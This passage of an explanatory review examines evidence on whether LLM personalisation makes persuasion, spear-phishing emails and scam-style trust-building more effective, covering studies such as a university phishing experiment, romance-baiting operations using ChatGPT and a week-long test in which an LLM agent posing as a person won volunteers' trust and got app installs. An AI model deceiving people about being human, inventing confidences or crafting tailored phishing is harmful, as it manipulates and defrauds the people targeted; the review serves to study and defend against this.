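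Argyle and colleagues also compared the text of the tailored and generic messages. The wording differed, but when another model summarised each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries overlapped heavily, so GPT-4 had mostly given people the same argument. A campaign that chose a different argument for each person might be more persuasive.

### Debates, personality and donations

Other experiments offer stronger evidence that tailoring works. The figure researchers quote most often comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had people debate either a human or GPT-4. In some debates, they gave GPT-4 its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With that information, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing people's agreement with its side. If a human opponent would move 30 people in 100 towards their side, GPT-4 would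 move about 44.

GPT-4 with personal data did better than humans without it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the human as "a persuader operating without personalization data", which readers could easily mistake for GPT-4 without the data. GPT-4 without the data also did better than humans, but by a smaller amount that could have been chance, as Timm and colleagues note. This suggests that the personal data helped, but it isn't strong evidence, because one result can be statistically significant and another not even when the difference between them is small.

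Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) compared personalised messages with non-personalised ones in four studies, using ChatGPT to match messages to people's personality or political ideology in areas such as consumer products, health and politics. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people found the matched messages more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more. These results favour tailoring, but some of them are only people's ratings of the messages. Someone might admire a charity's appeal and still not donate, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings can overstate real persuasion.

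Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured real but tiny donations. Americans read six short posts from cancer charities and could split a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to somebody quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

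In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalised ones.

Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. That may be right, but the AI-written posts were the same in both experiments, so an improvement due to the human writers would be little evidence of how well AI tailors messages. The sums were also so small that personalising gained only about a quarter of a cent.

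| Study | Design | Data used | Outcome | Effect of personalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Replies to 478 Reddit posts | Five traits guessed from past posts | Deltas | 1.2 points more than generic, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chats, 76,977 people in all | Stated opinions, reasons and demographics | Agreement | 0.43 points more than generic |
| Argyle and colleagues | Messages and chats, 3,681 people in all | Survey answers | Policy views | No detectable gain |
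| Salvi and colleagues | Live debates | Six demographic facts | Agreement | 81.2% higher odds, but compared with humans |
| Matz and colleagues | Four studies of written appeals | Personality or ideology | Ratings, willingness to pay or donate | Better than non-personalised |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Charity posts, 658 people | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Donations | No clear gain; false profiles did worse |
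| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Charity posts, 642 people | The same | Donations | 2.6 points more than generic |

### Learning which old posts matter

None of these experiments made full use of a person's posting history. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, using a system that is trained to choose which of a person's old posts to use. Their data came from ChangeMyView, where posters had an average of 784 earlier posts and comments.

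An LLM reads someone's current post and generates questions about other things that might matter about them. For a post about health policy, one question might be how the person feels about governments interfering in individual choices. The LLM then searches the person's history for an answer. A second LLM summarises the results, and a third uses the summary to predict whether a particular reply will win a delta.

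Nobody knows which of a person's old posts reveal how to persuade them, so the researchers had to find out by trial and error. They sorted old posts into random groups of five, had an LLM write a profile from each group, and measured how well each profile helped predict the deltas people had awarded. They gave high scores to posts that contributed to successful profiles, then trained the search to find similar posts.

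When Llama 3.3 made the predictions, the system raised its F1 score from 33% to 47%. The gain was smaller when Llama rated pairs of replies in which only one had won a delta. It rated the winner higher 68% of the time, up from 65%. GPT-4o mini's F1 score barely improved, and it got slightly worse at rating the pairs. Much of Llama's improvement came from better summaries, since summaries of randomly chosen posts already raised its F1 score to 43%.

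Unhelpful posts were more likely than helpful ones to be about the same subject as the current post. A model might therefore predict Wendy's reaction to an argument about energy prices better from how she handles disagreements over moths than from another complaint about her energy bill.

But the models disagreed about which posts were useful. On average, any two shared only one or two of their top five. If certain posts revealed how to persuade a person, the models should have agreed more often, so the system may partly have learned the quirks of each model. The system also only predicts reactions, and nobody has shown that messages written with its help would change more minds.

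In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had an older LLM reply to toxic political comments on Reddit, sometimes after reading ten of the commenter's earlier posts or a summary of twenty. Some simple combinations of the conversation and the commenter's history produced better replies than the generic method, but many of the 36 set-ups produced no improvement or made the replies worse. Hired readers judged the replies, so it is unclear how the commenters would have reacted. Cima and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Bär and others in which LLM replies written for particular hateful posts could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting.

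### Why the results differ

Perhaps tailoring has mostly failed because demographic facts are poor guides to what persuades a person. Wendy shares her age and sex with millions of people who disagree with each other about almost everything. Park and colleagues' results support this, since demographic profiles helped Llama 3.3 less than profiles made for the task, and with GPT-4o mini they were much worse than no profile. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave LLMs people's own reasons for their opinions and still found only a small gain.

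A generic chatbot may also get the information it needs during the conversation. If Wendy tells it that she opposes a tax because her father lives on a fixed income, it can respond to that without having read her old posts. On ChangeMyView, the post itself explains the author's view, so the generic replies in the Zurich experiment could address it. This probably explains part of why tailoring produced only a small gain in conversations. It doesn't explain why the tailored message in Argyle and colleagues' study did no better than the generic one, since the readers of the generic message hadn't told the LLM anything.

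Tailoring might work better with information that people don't put into words. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot live readings of people's heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards its position in 53% of conversations when it had the readings and in 26% when it did not. Only 24 people took part, and the chatbot with the readings also had instructions to infer people's state and adapt its tone, so the instructions may explain some of the difference.

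The best-supported explanation for the political results is that strong facts persuade nearly everyone. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so one or two extra claims were associated with as much added persuasion as personalising. The LLM was less persuasive when told to recast the issue in moral terms than when given the basic instruction. Argyle and colleagues found that people with different starting opinions generally showed the same pattern, and no method clearly outperformed the others.

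The claims didn't all have to be true to persuade people. When one version of GPT-4o had instructions to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to fabricate information led it to make more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. LLMs seem to make more mistakes when they make more claims, and people seem to respond to the number of claims.

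This explanation may not apply outside politics. An LLM can find dozens of facts about tax policy, but there are few good arguments for sending bank details to a stranger, so a fraudster may have to rely more on what he knows about Wendy.

The studies also disagree partly because they measured different things. Matz and colleagues found gains in ratings and stated willingness, while the large political studies measured changes of opinion. But tailored messages don't always get higher ratings. In the second donation experiment, readers rated personalised and generic AI posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, even though personalised posts by people and AI together raised more money.

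These experiments tailored messages to demographics, opinions and general personality traits. None tested a message built around a private worry such as a parent's illness, though a manipulator would probably find such worries most useful. The small average gains can't rule out a large effect on a few people whose worry the profiler has identified correctly.

### How long changed opinions last

A brief change of opinion is of little use to a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Nobody has directly measured how quickly the gain from personalising fades, but at the same rate it would shrink from 0.43 points to less than 0.2 in a month.

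Changes in belief can last longer. Caffier and colleagues describe a study by Thomas Costello and others in which 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with an LLM that responded to the reasons they gave. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. The study doesn't show that personalising made the change last, because an LLM can hardly argue with someone about a conspiracy theory without responding to what that person says.

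All of these effects followed one or two conversations. Repeated contact may work differently. In a five-day study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues found that repeated contact changed people's feelings about a chatbot more than personalisation did.

### How accurate a profile has to be

Most of the experiments above used information that people had supplied about themselves, but a profiler has to guess. Suppose that tailoring to a correct guess improves a message by *g* compared with a generic one, and tailoring to a wrong guess makes it worse by *l*. If the guess is right with probability *p*, the average effect of tailoring is:

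*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

Tailoring pays only if this is above zero, so *pg* must be greater than (1 − *p*)*l*. Adding *pl* to both sides gives *p*(*g* + *l*) > *l*, and therefore:

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

Tailoring helps on average only if the profiler guesses right more than half the time, assuming a wrong guess reduces persuasion as much as a right one increases it. If a wrong guess does twice as much harm, the threshold rises to two-thirds.

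Guesses about whether someone is above average on a personality trait are typically about 60% accurate. At that accuracy, tailoring increases persuasion on average as long as a wrong guess reduces it by less than one and a half times what a correct guess adds. The benefit may still be tiny. If a correct guess adds the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found, tailoring would add 0.26 points on average when wrong guesses have no effect, and only 0.09 when they reduce persuasion by as much as correct guesses increase it.

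The second donation experiment makes it possible to estimate both *g* and *l*, with very different answers for different outcomes.

| Outcome | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Accuracy needed | Average effect at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus donated, all posts | 2.6 points | 0.1 points | 4% | 1.5 points better |
| Likes, all posts (−1 to 1) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 50% | 0.01 better |
| Likes, AI-written posts only | 0.03 | 0.19 | 86% | 0.06 worse |
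| Persuasiveness rating, AI-written posts only (1 to 7) | None | 0.39 | No accuracy is enough | 0.16 worse |

The loss in donations is very uncertain. Given the spread of the results, it could plausibly have been 2 points, which would increase the accuracy needed to 43%. Tailoring at 60% accuracy would still raise more money than sending everybody the generic post, but it would make the AI-written posts less popular.

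A real profiler's mistakes would usually be milder than the ones in this experiment, where a false profile was the opposite of the true one in nearly every respect. Suppose a profiler guessed four traits, each with two possible values, with 60% accuracy and independent mistakes. All four guesses would be wrong about 3% of the time and right about 13% of the time. Most of the profiles would be partly right, and the experiment doesn't show how people react to those.

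A profiler can also tailor messages only for people he is confident about and send everyone else the generic message. Suppose a wrong guess does twice as much harm as a right one does good, so that he must be right 67% of the time to break even. Tailoring to everyone's predicted extraversion at 60% accuracy would then do more harm than good. But tailoring only for the 10% of people with the highest predicted extraversion would help, since about 71% of those guesses would be right.

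He sometimes doesn't have to guess what Wendy likes. She has been writing about moths for six years, for example.

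## Tailored messages that ask for an action: evidence from phishing

Getting Wendy to click a link is easier than changing her mind about carers' benefits. To change her mind, an argument has to outweigh what she already believes, and she may go on thinking about it for days. An email about a moth count in her county only has to look relevant and genuine for the few seconds before she clicks, and any doubts she has afterwards come too late. Personalising might therefore matter more in phishing than in the experiments on opinions, where it usually added little.

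Phishing emails try to make people click a link, open a file or give away a password. *Spear phishing* tailors the email to one recipient. Researchers usually measure the *click rate*, the share of delivered emails whose link the recipient clicked. A click is an action rather than a rating or a stated intention, but a theft usually also requires the victim to type in a password or download something.

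### The largest experiment

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The researchers found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of them (51.8%).

For 3,310 of these people, LLMs did both the research and the writing. One picked out relevant details from the first five search results for the person's email address, another turned them into a profile, and a third chose a fictitious sender and wrote an email. Most of the emails were about university matters such as conferences and seminars. For another 100 people, chosen at random, an experienced security researcher wrote emails by hand from the same kind of information, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, either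 a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a human-written message about the university's file-sharing service.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by LLMs | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper's headline figure for the LLMs is 10.0%, which is the share of emails sent rather than delivered.)

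The university had warned its employees a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all of these rates. The study also used small, freely downloadable LLMs, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal trial. A criminal with a current model might do better than 10%.

### Did personalising triple the click rate?

According to the paper's abstract, LLM-based spear phishing "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing. But everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while 85% of those who got a generic one had none. These groups may differ in other ways. For example, people with no web presence might include more student workers and technicians who rarely read their university email.

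The researchers foresaw this problem, so they also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Of the 547 who received them, 32 (5.9%) clicked, compared with 3.6% of people without public information. Among people with public information, then, personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones, not three times. Because the generic click rate is based on only 32 clicks, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5. Personalised emails got 2.1 times as many clicks as the human-written generic email and 1.5 times as many as the LLM-written one, though the difference from the LLM-written email could be due to chance.

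BIFOLD, the research institute of some of the authors, adds to the confusion in its summary, *AI Goes Phishing*. It says in one place that personalised AI emails were three times as effective as generic ones, and in another that they got 2.4 times as many clicks. In the paper, the 2.4 figure is for hand-written personalised emails, which were that many times as effective as the LLMs' personalised emails.

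Even the fairer comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing something about the recipient, because the emails also differed in topic. A generic conference invitation might have attracted more academics than a survey or a notice about file sharing.

### Why people with the longest profiles clicked least

Czybik and colleagues divided people into three groups by the length of the profile an LLM had written about them, and found that the LLM's emails were less convincing to people with longer profiles. One would expect the opposite, because a longer profile gives the LLM more information about the recipient.

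| Length of profile | Click rate, personalised by LLMs | Click rate, both generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

For people with long profiles, personalising made almost no difference.

The researchers think the LLMs handled long profiles badly. In their view, a model given only two or three facts tended to repeat them, so the recipient recognised them, while a model given a lot of material paraphrased it and drifted into generalities. Their evidence is the overlap in words between emails and profiles. About 70% of the emails based on long profiles shared hardly any of their most frequent words with the profile, compared with 62% to 65% for the other groups. The typical email contained 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter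 one. These differences seem too small to explain why the click rate halved, and a short email will contain a smaller share of a long profile anyway. The researchers also kept the clicks anonymous, so they could not check whether emails with more details from the profile did better.

People with long profiles clicked on the generic emails about as often as everyone else, which suggests that general wariness doesn't explain why they clicked less on the tailored ones. This is weak evidence, because with only 10 clicks their true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 10%. They may be wary only of certain kinds of message, which would fit the numbers better. Many of the longest profiles probably belong to senior academics, who receive a lot of unsolicited conference invitations and have learned to ignore them, but might still treat a message about file sharing like anybody else.

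The security researcher had the same information as the LLMs, but the researcher's hand-written emails got more than twice as many clicks. This suggests that the LLMs' emails did worse at least partly because the LLMs didn't use the information as well as they could have.

### One good email for a whole group

A smaller experiment also raises doubts about how much individual profiling adds. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 volunteers, mostly through universities, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". In two of the four groups, an AI tool researched each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote them individual emails. The click rate was 54% for the emails produced without human help, 56% for those people could correct, and 12% for a reworked spam email.

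The fourth group received an email written by human experts, which also had a 54% click rate. The experts hadn't researched the recipients individually. They wrote about a research project broad enough to interest people in many fields, and the email appeared to come from a well-known researcher and gave a deadline for applying. So one well-chosen message for a whole group did as well as a separate message for each person. The spam email was a much weaker comparison, and the gap between its 12% and the 54% reflects good writing and a good topic as much as profiling.

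With about 25 people in each group, though, a true difference of more than 20 percentage points between the experts and the AI could have gone unnoticed. A formatting error also changed how the link looked in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13.

*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis from Utrecht University, reports a similar result from a phishing exercise at a professional services firm. AI-personalised emails did better than generic emails from earlier exercises. But emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests too much personal detail may make people suspicious.

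### Which details help

Personal details seem to help when they are correct and fit the recipient's routine. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each. Emails at the lowest level of detail used only the name of the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a colleague's name and a project they shared. People said they would open the link in 31.9% of emails at the lowest level, about 36% at each of the two middle levels, and 43.0% at the highest. Only the highest level was clearly better than the lowest.

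Everyone knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so these percentages can't predict what people would do with emails in a real inbox. The participants' explanations are more useful. They mentioned personal details as a reason to believe an email 220 times and as a reason to doubt one 109 times. One person who was asked to bring lesson plans pointed out, "I don't do lesson plans". Others would have expected a phone call or a message on Microsoft Teams instead of an email.

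These workers had supplied the details themselves, whereas a criminal's software has to find them and can easily pick the wrong person. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026) tested a system that starts with only an email address. It chose the right name about half the time. The topic it picked for its email suited the profile it had built in 85.5% of cases but suited the real person in only 50.5%, so many of its emails were in effect well tailored to somebody else. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built found the wrong person in only 4% of cases, but it started with each volunteer's university and field.

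Information can still be useful to a phisher, even though longer profiles did worse. A colleague's name and a current project may be more useful than several paragraphs of biography. Wendy's forum posts contain a few such details, such as the name of another member who traps moths nearby, but somebody has to notice which ones matter.

### Ratings of emails based on Instagram posts

In the study closest to Wendy's case, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected 3,268 posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and had five LLMs write 17,916 phishing emails to the account owners. They did not send the emails. Other LLMs rated 75% to 92% of them as personalised, depending on which model wrote them, compared with 8.6% of a sample of real phishing emails.

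The researchers also asked 70 people to rate how suspicious a few of the emails looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI emails averaged 2.75, genuine office emails 3.11, and real phishing emails 4.44. The AI emails therefore looked less suspicious than the genuine ones, but the genuine ones came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a stranger's old work emails may well look odd.

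None of the raters was the person an email was written for, and the researchers had removed personal identifiers. The raters could therefore tell whether an email sounded personal, but not whether it fit the recipient. For example, they might think an email congratulating Wendy on a butterfly photograph was friendly even if she would find it ridiculous. The study shows that LLMs write more plausible phishing emails than many criminals do, but it does not show that people are more likely to click when an email draws on their posts.

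It does give another hint that a phisher needs little material. Posts after the first 10 to 15 added little new information, and each email typically included only one or two real details from the person's posts. The LLMs made up most of the other names and places.

### Cost per message

Personalised emails used to be expensive because somebody had to research each recipient. The security researcher at TU Braunschweig took nearly 12 hours to produce 100 emails. The LLMs produced 4,010 in about 50 hours on one graphics processor. This cost roughly $120 including the web searches, or $0.03 per email. Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues estimate less than one cent for the writing alone.

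Personalising 100 emails at $0.03 each costs $3. In the fairer comparison above, it gained about 4.5 clicks, so each extra click cost about 66 cents. Whether that is profitable depends on how many clicks lead to a theft, which none of these experiments measured. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, but they had to take their success rates from ordinary online marketing. They assume that each theft brings in $136 and that 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to one. At the low end, a click is worth 82 cents, so personalising would barely pay for itself. At their middle estimate of 2.35%, a click is worth about $3.20.

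### Defences

Spam filters can't reliably catch these emails by their wording. In Czybik and colleagues' study, the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949. LLMs may do better. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious various emails were, it flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 genuine ones. But with so few genuine emails, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make it useless as a filter. Results also differed greatly between models. Claude flagged all 51 of the AI-written emails the volunteers received, while GPT-4o flagged only 15%.

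People can also make it harder to link their email address to other information about them. The software at TU Braunschweig started from email addresses, and it couldn't personalise messages for the 48% of employees whose addresses turned up nothing. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that a university has to publish some names and roles, but suggest leaving out unnecessary personal details. Removing only some of those details may not help much, since people with short profiles clicked at least as often as those with longer ones. Wendy could protect herself better by using a separate address for the moth forum and never publishing it alongside her name.

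Many of the workers in Francia and colleagues' study treated correct personal details as a reason to believe an email. Among those who wouldn't have clicked, the share who would have reported the email also fell, from 37% at the lowest level of personalisation to 28% at the highest, while more would have deleted it. Reports matter because they let security staff warn everyone else. Training could teach people that a correct personal detail doesn't show that a message is genuine. It is safer to judge the request, and to check anything unusual through another channel, such as a phone number the recipient already has. But earlier studies disagree about whether phishing training works, and the employees at TU Braunschweig had received training material only a week before the first emails.

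Even good training would leave an organisation exposed, because an attacker may need only one click. If an attacker emails a department of 50 people who decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Training that halved the click rate would reduce this only to 92%. Even a generic email with a click rate of 4% would get at least one click 87% of the time.

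Czybik and colleagues therefore most strongly emphasize technical safeguards that make a single click harmless. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password is not enough to get into an account. Companies can open risky files in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where malicious software can't reach anything else. They can also give each employee access only to the systems they need, which limits what an intruder can do with one person's account.

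Wendy can turn on multi-factor authentication for her email and bank accounts. This would help protect them if she typed her password into a fake website, but it wouldn't help if a friend she had come to trust over several weeks persuaded her to send the money herself.

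## How an AI system builds trust over repeated conversations

A stranger who wants Wendy to send him money first has to gain her trust, which usually takes weeks of conversation. In experiments, LLMs have earned people's trust this way without knowing anything about them beforehand. Giving an LLM personal information has made little difference so far, although none of these experiments gave it a person's old posts.

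### How conversation creates closeness

People tend to warm to someone who listens closely, confides in them, shares their interests, remembers what they said and keeps in touch. An LLM can do or imitate all of this using only the conversation, but an archive like Wendy's would give it an advantage from the start.

| What builds closeness | What conversation supplies | What Wendy's archive could add |
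|---|---|---|
| Attentive replies | Whatever she has just written | Background she hasn't mentioned, such as her father's illness |
| Mutual disclosure | Confidences she offers in return for the partner's | A subject for an invented confidence, such as a sick parent |
| Shared interests and values | Whatever comes up in the first few chats | Moths, from the first message |
| Remembered details | Everything since they met | Six years of earlier details |
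| Regular contact | The times when she tends to reply | The hours when she usually posts |

LLMs are good at seeming attentive, partly because they can keep writing long replies. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared AI and human listeners over repeated conversations. The AI wrote an average of 57 words per turn, and the human listeners wrote 15. People also wrote more to the AI, averaging 29 words per turn compared with 21 to the human listeners, so a manipulator using an AI would learn more about them. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people felt closer to an AI when its replies were warmer, more competent or more empathetic. Warmth made the most difference, and competence stopped helping beyond a moderate level.

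Confiding in someone also encourages them to confide in return. In 1973, the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by gradually telling each other more, and more intimate, things. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026) tested a 15-minute version of this process on 492 students in Germany. Each student exchanged answers to questions with a partner, then chose one of nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt. When the questions were personal and students believed their partner was human, they felt closer after reading an LLM's answers (4.48 out of 9) than after reading a real person's (3.85). Small talk produced no clear difference.

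The LLM had invented all the personal details it shared. Its answers contained more words about itself, emotions and other people than the humans' answers did, and students tended to feel closer to partners who used more of these words. The correlation was only 0.24, and the comparison used just six human and six AI partners, so other differences between them may also have mattered. But attentiveness and memory can't explain the closeness, because the partners' answers were all written in advance and didn't respond to anything the students said.

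A manipulator with Wendy's archive could start by talking about moths and later falsely claim that his mother has Parkinson's disease. But if he asked about Wendy's father before she had mentioned him, she might wonder how he knew.

### Romance-baiting scams

*Romance baiting* is a fraud in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues give the most detailed account of AI's role in this fraud in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors whom crime syndicates had forced to run scams from guarded compounds.

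The researchers divide the scam into three stages. In the *hook*, workers contact large numbers of people, often by pretending to have the wrong number, and drop those who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. In the *line*, they become part of the target's daily life through frequent messages, emotional support and invented life stories, and gradually let slip how well their investments are doing. In the *sinker*, a more senior scammer usually takes over and introduces a fake investment platform. Victims see false profits and may be able to withdraw a little money at first. When they try to withdraw more, the scammers invent fees or account problems to get further payments.

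One victim said she resisted for a long time and "fell into the trap gradually." When she told her supposed boyfriend that his investments sounded risky, he praised her caution and apologised for making her uncomfortable. Then he asked her to help manage his account and talked about the life they would build together.

Most of the work in these scams is conversation. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the conversational stages, the hook and the line. The paper's abstract applies this figure to scam labour in general, but it seems to come from that one division.

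The workers build a profile by asking questions. A trafficking survivor said that in the first few conversations, workers had to learn each person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. Wendy's archive already has several of these facts, so it could save a scammer some questions and help him decide whether she was worth the effort. But many people would tell a friendly stranger most of these things anyway.

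From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it mainly to translate messages, adjust the tone and draft replies from the conversation so far, which they then copied and pasted. The researchers heard of no operation in which an AI ran the whole line stage by itself. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an LLM.

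### A seven-day test

To test whether an LLM could manage the line stage alone, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers, for a modest payment, for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was a person and the other was an LLM agent. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic.

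The human partners were university employees with six hours of training. They and the AI agent each had an invented life story and a daily plan based on real scammers' playbooks. The agent, which mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also had summaries of the previous days' conversations. It imitated the way people text and sometimes started conversations.

At the end of the week, the 22 volunteers who had finished answered questions about how much they trusted each partner. The LLM scored higher overall (*p* = 0.007, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 7 times in 1,000 if people trusted both kinds of partner equally). It did clearly better on emotional trust and on how connected people felt. Its lead on reliability, which covered things like keeping promises, could have been due to chance.

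As a direct test of exploitable trust, each partner asked the volunteer on the last day to install a harmless app. According to the paper, 46% installed it for the LLM (roughly 10 of the 22 people) and 18% for the human (roughly 4).

But the difference is only about six people. Every volunteer had both partners, so a test for chance depends on how many people complied with only one of them. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's. The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the LLM recommended a productivity app, with a different excuse, and some people may have found the productivity app more useful.

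Volunteers typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM. One called it "a very good listener", and another said talking to it was "almost addictive". The extra messages may have resulted from trust or helped to create it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the LLM's reply quality from the effect of more contact.

Some volunteers suspected that they were talking to an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them changed their minds. When the LLM forgot one person's name, they accepted that it was just being forgetful. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. It's also much easier to pick the more machine-like of two partners than to suspect a new friend when nobody has mentioned AI.

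The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The volunteers came from a university community and its contacts, and had agreed to talk every day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. They gave reasons unrelated to the study, but those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more. The human partners had far less practice than real scammers and faced no threat of violence if they failed. The result shows that an LLM can win more trust than briefly trained university staff, but not that it can outdo a professional scammer. An app also costs nothing to install, so we can't infer that 46% of people would have sent money.

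### What the missing archive means

Neither partner used the volunteers' past posts. The agent knew only what the volunteers told it during the week, which was enough to make many of them trust it. People who never post anything are therefore still vulnerable to this kind of manipulation if they are willing to chat.

The experiment can't show how much an archive would have added. It might have added little, since the volunteers soon told the LLM about their lives. An archive would probably be more useful in the hook stage, which the experiment skipped. Wendy would probably ignore a wrong-number text, but she might well answer a question about an unusual moth she had photographed.

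### Personalisation and repeated contact

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing what a profile adds. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them and no memory of earlier conversations. A second group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations. The third group's chatbot had a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies, life events and circumstances. Everybody knew they were talking to an AI.

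People felt closer to all three chatbots as the days passed. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, and neither memory nor the profile made a detectable difference. People also found the chatbots increasingly competent and useful, and said their conversations were becoming more intimate. They noticed the personalisation, so the chatbots' failure to use the information they had can't explain the result.

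Repeated contact may not explain the whole rise. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how the answers would have changed without one. Some of the increase could have come from the choice of daily topics or from answering the same questions five times.

| Outcome | With repeated contact, in every group | With memory or a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Rose | No detectable difference |
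| Competence and usefulness | Rose | No detectable difference |
| Intimacy of conversations, as people described it | Rose | No detectable difference |
| Personal details in people's messages | Rose | Rose faster with memory |
| Willingness to take advice | Rose | Started lower with both, then rose faster with the profile |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Tested only at the end | No detectable difference |

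People seemed to reveal more to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The number of personal details in each conversation rose by about 0.25 a day with that chatbot and 0.16 a day with the ordinary one. People in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may have been revealing more without noticing. But their average over the five days was only slightly higher (3.3 details against 3.0), and the difference could be due to chance.

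The results on advice are harder to interpret. After the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice. The researchers suggest that people may have found it intrusive for a chatbot to know things about them so early. That could explain the result for the profile group, but the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Both groups' chatbots had the same instructions to personalise their replies, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may have caused the difference. Over the next four days, the profile group closed about half of the gap.

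The study also found signs that advice from an AI can affect how people feel about asking others for advice. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot than friends or experts, and had become more accepting of people sharing intimate information with chatbots. When someone consults a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend has less of a chance to point out a mistake.

Akbulut and colleagues cite a longer, four-week experiment by Hannah Kirk and others, which also found that access to earlier chats didn't make an AI more likeable or engaging. But that access did make people more inclined to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

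None of this settles what a secret profile could do. Akbulut and colleagues' participants had filled in the questionnaire themselves, and the researchers told the chatbot not to guess anything beyond their answers. Wendy would assume that a chatbot that mentioned moths had read her answers, but if a stranger on the forum mentioned them, she might think she had found someone like her.

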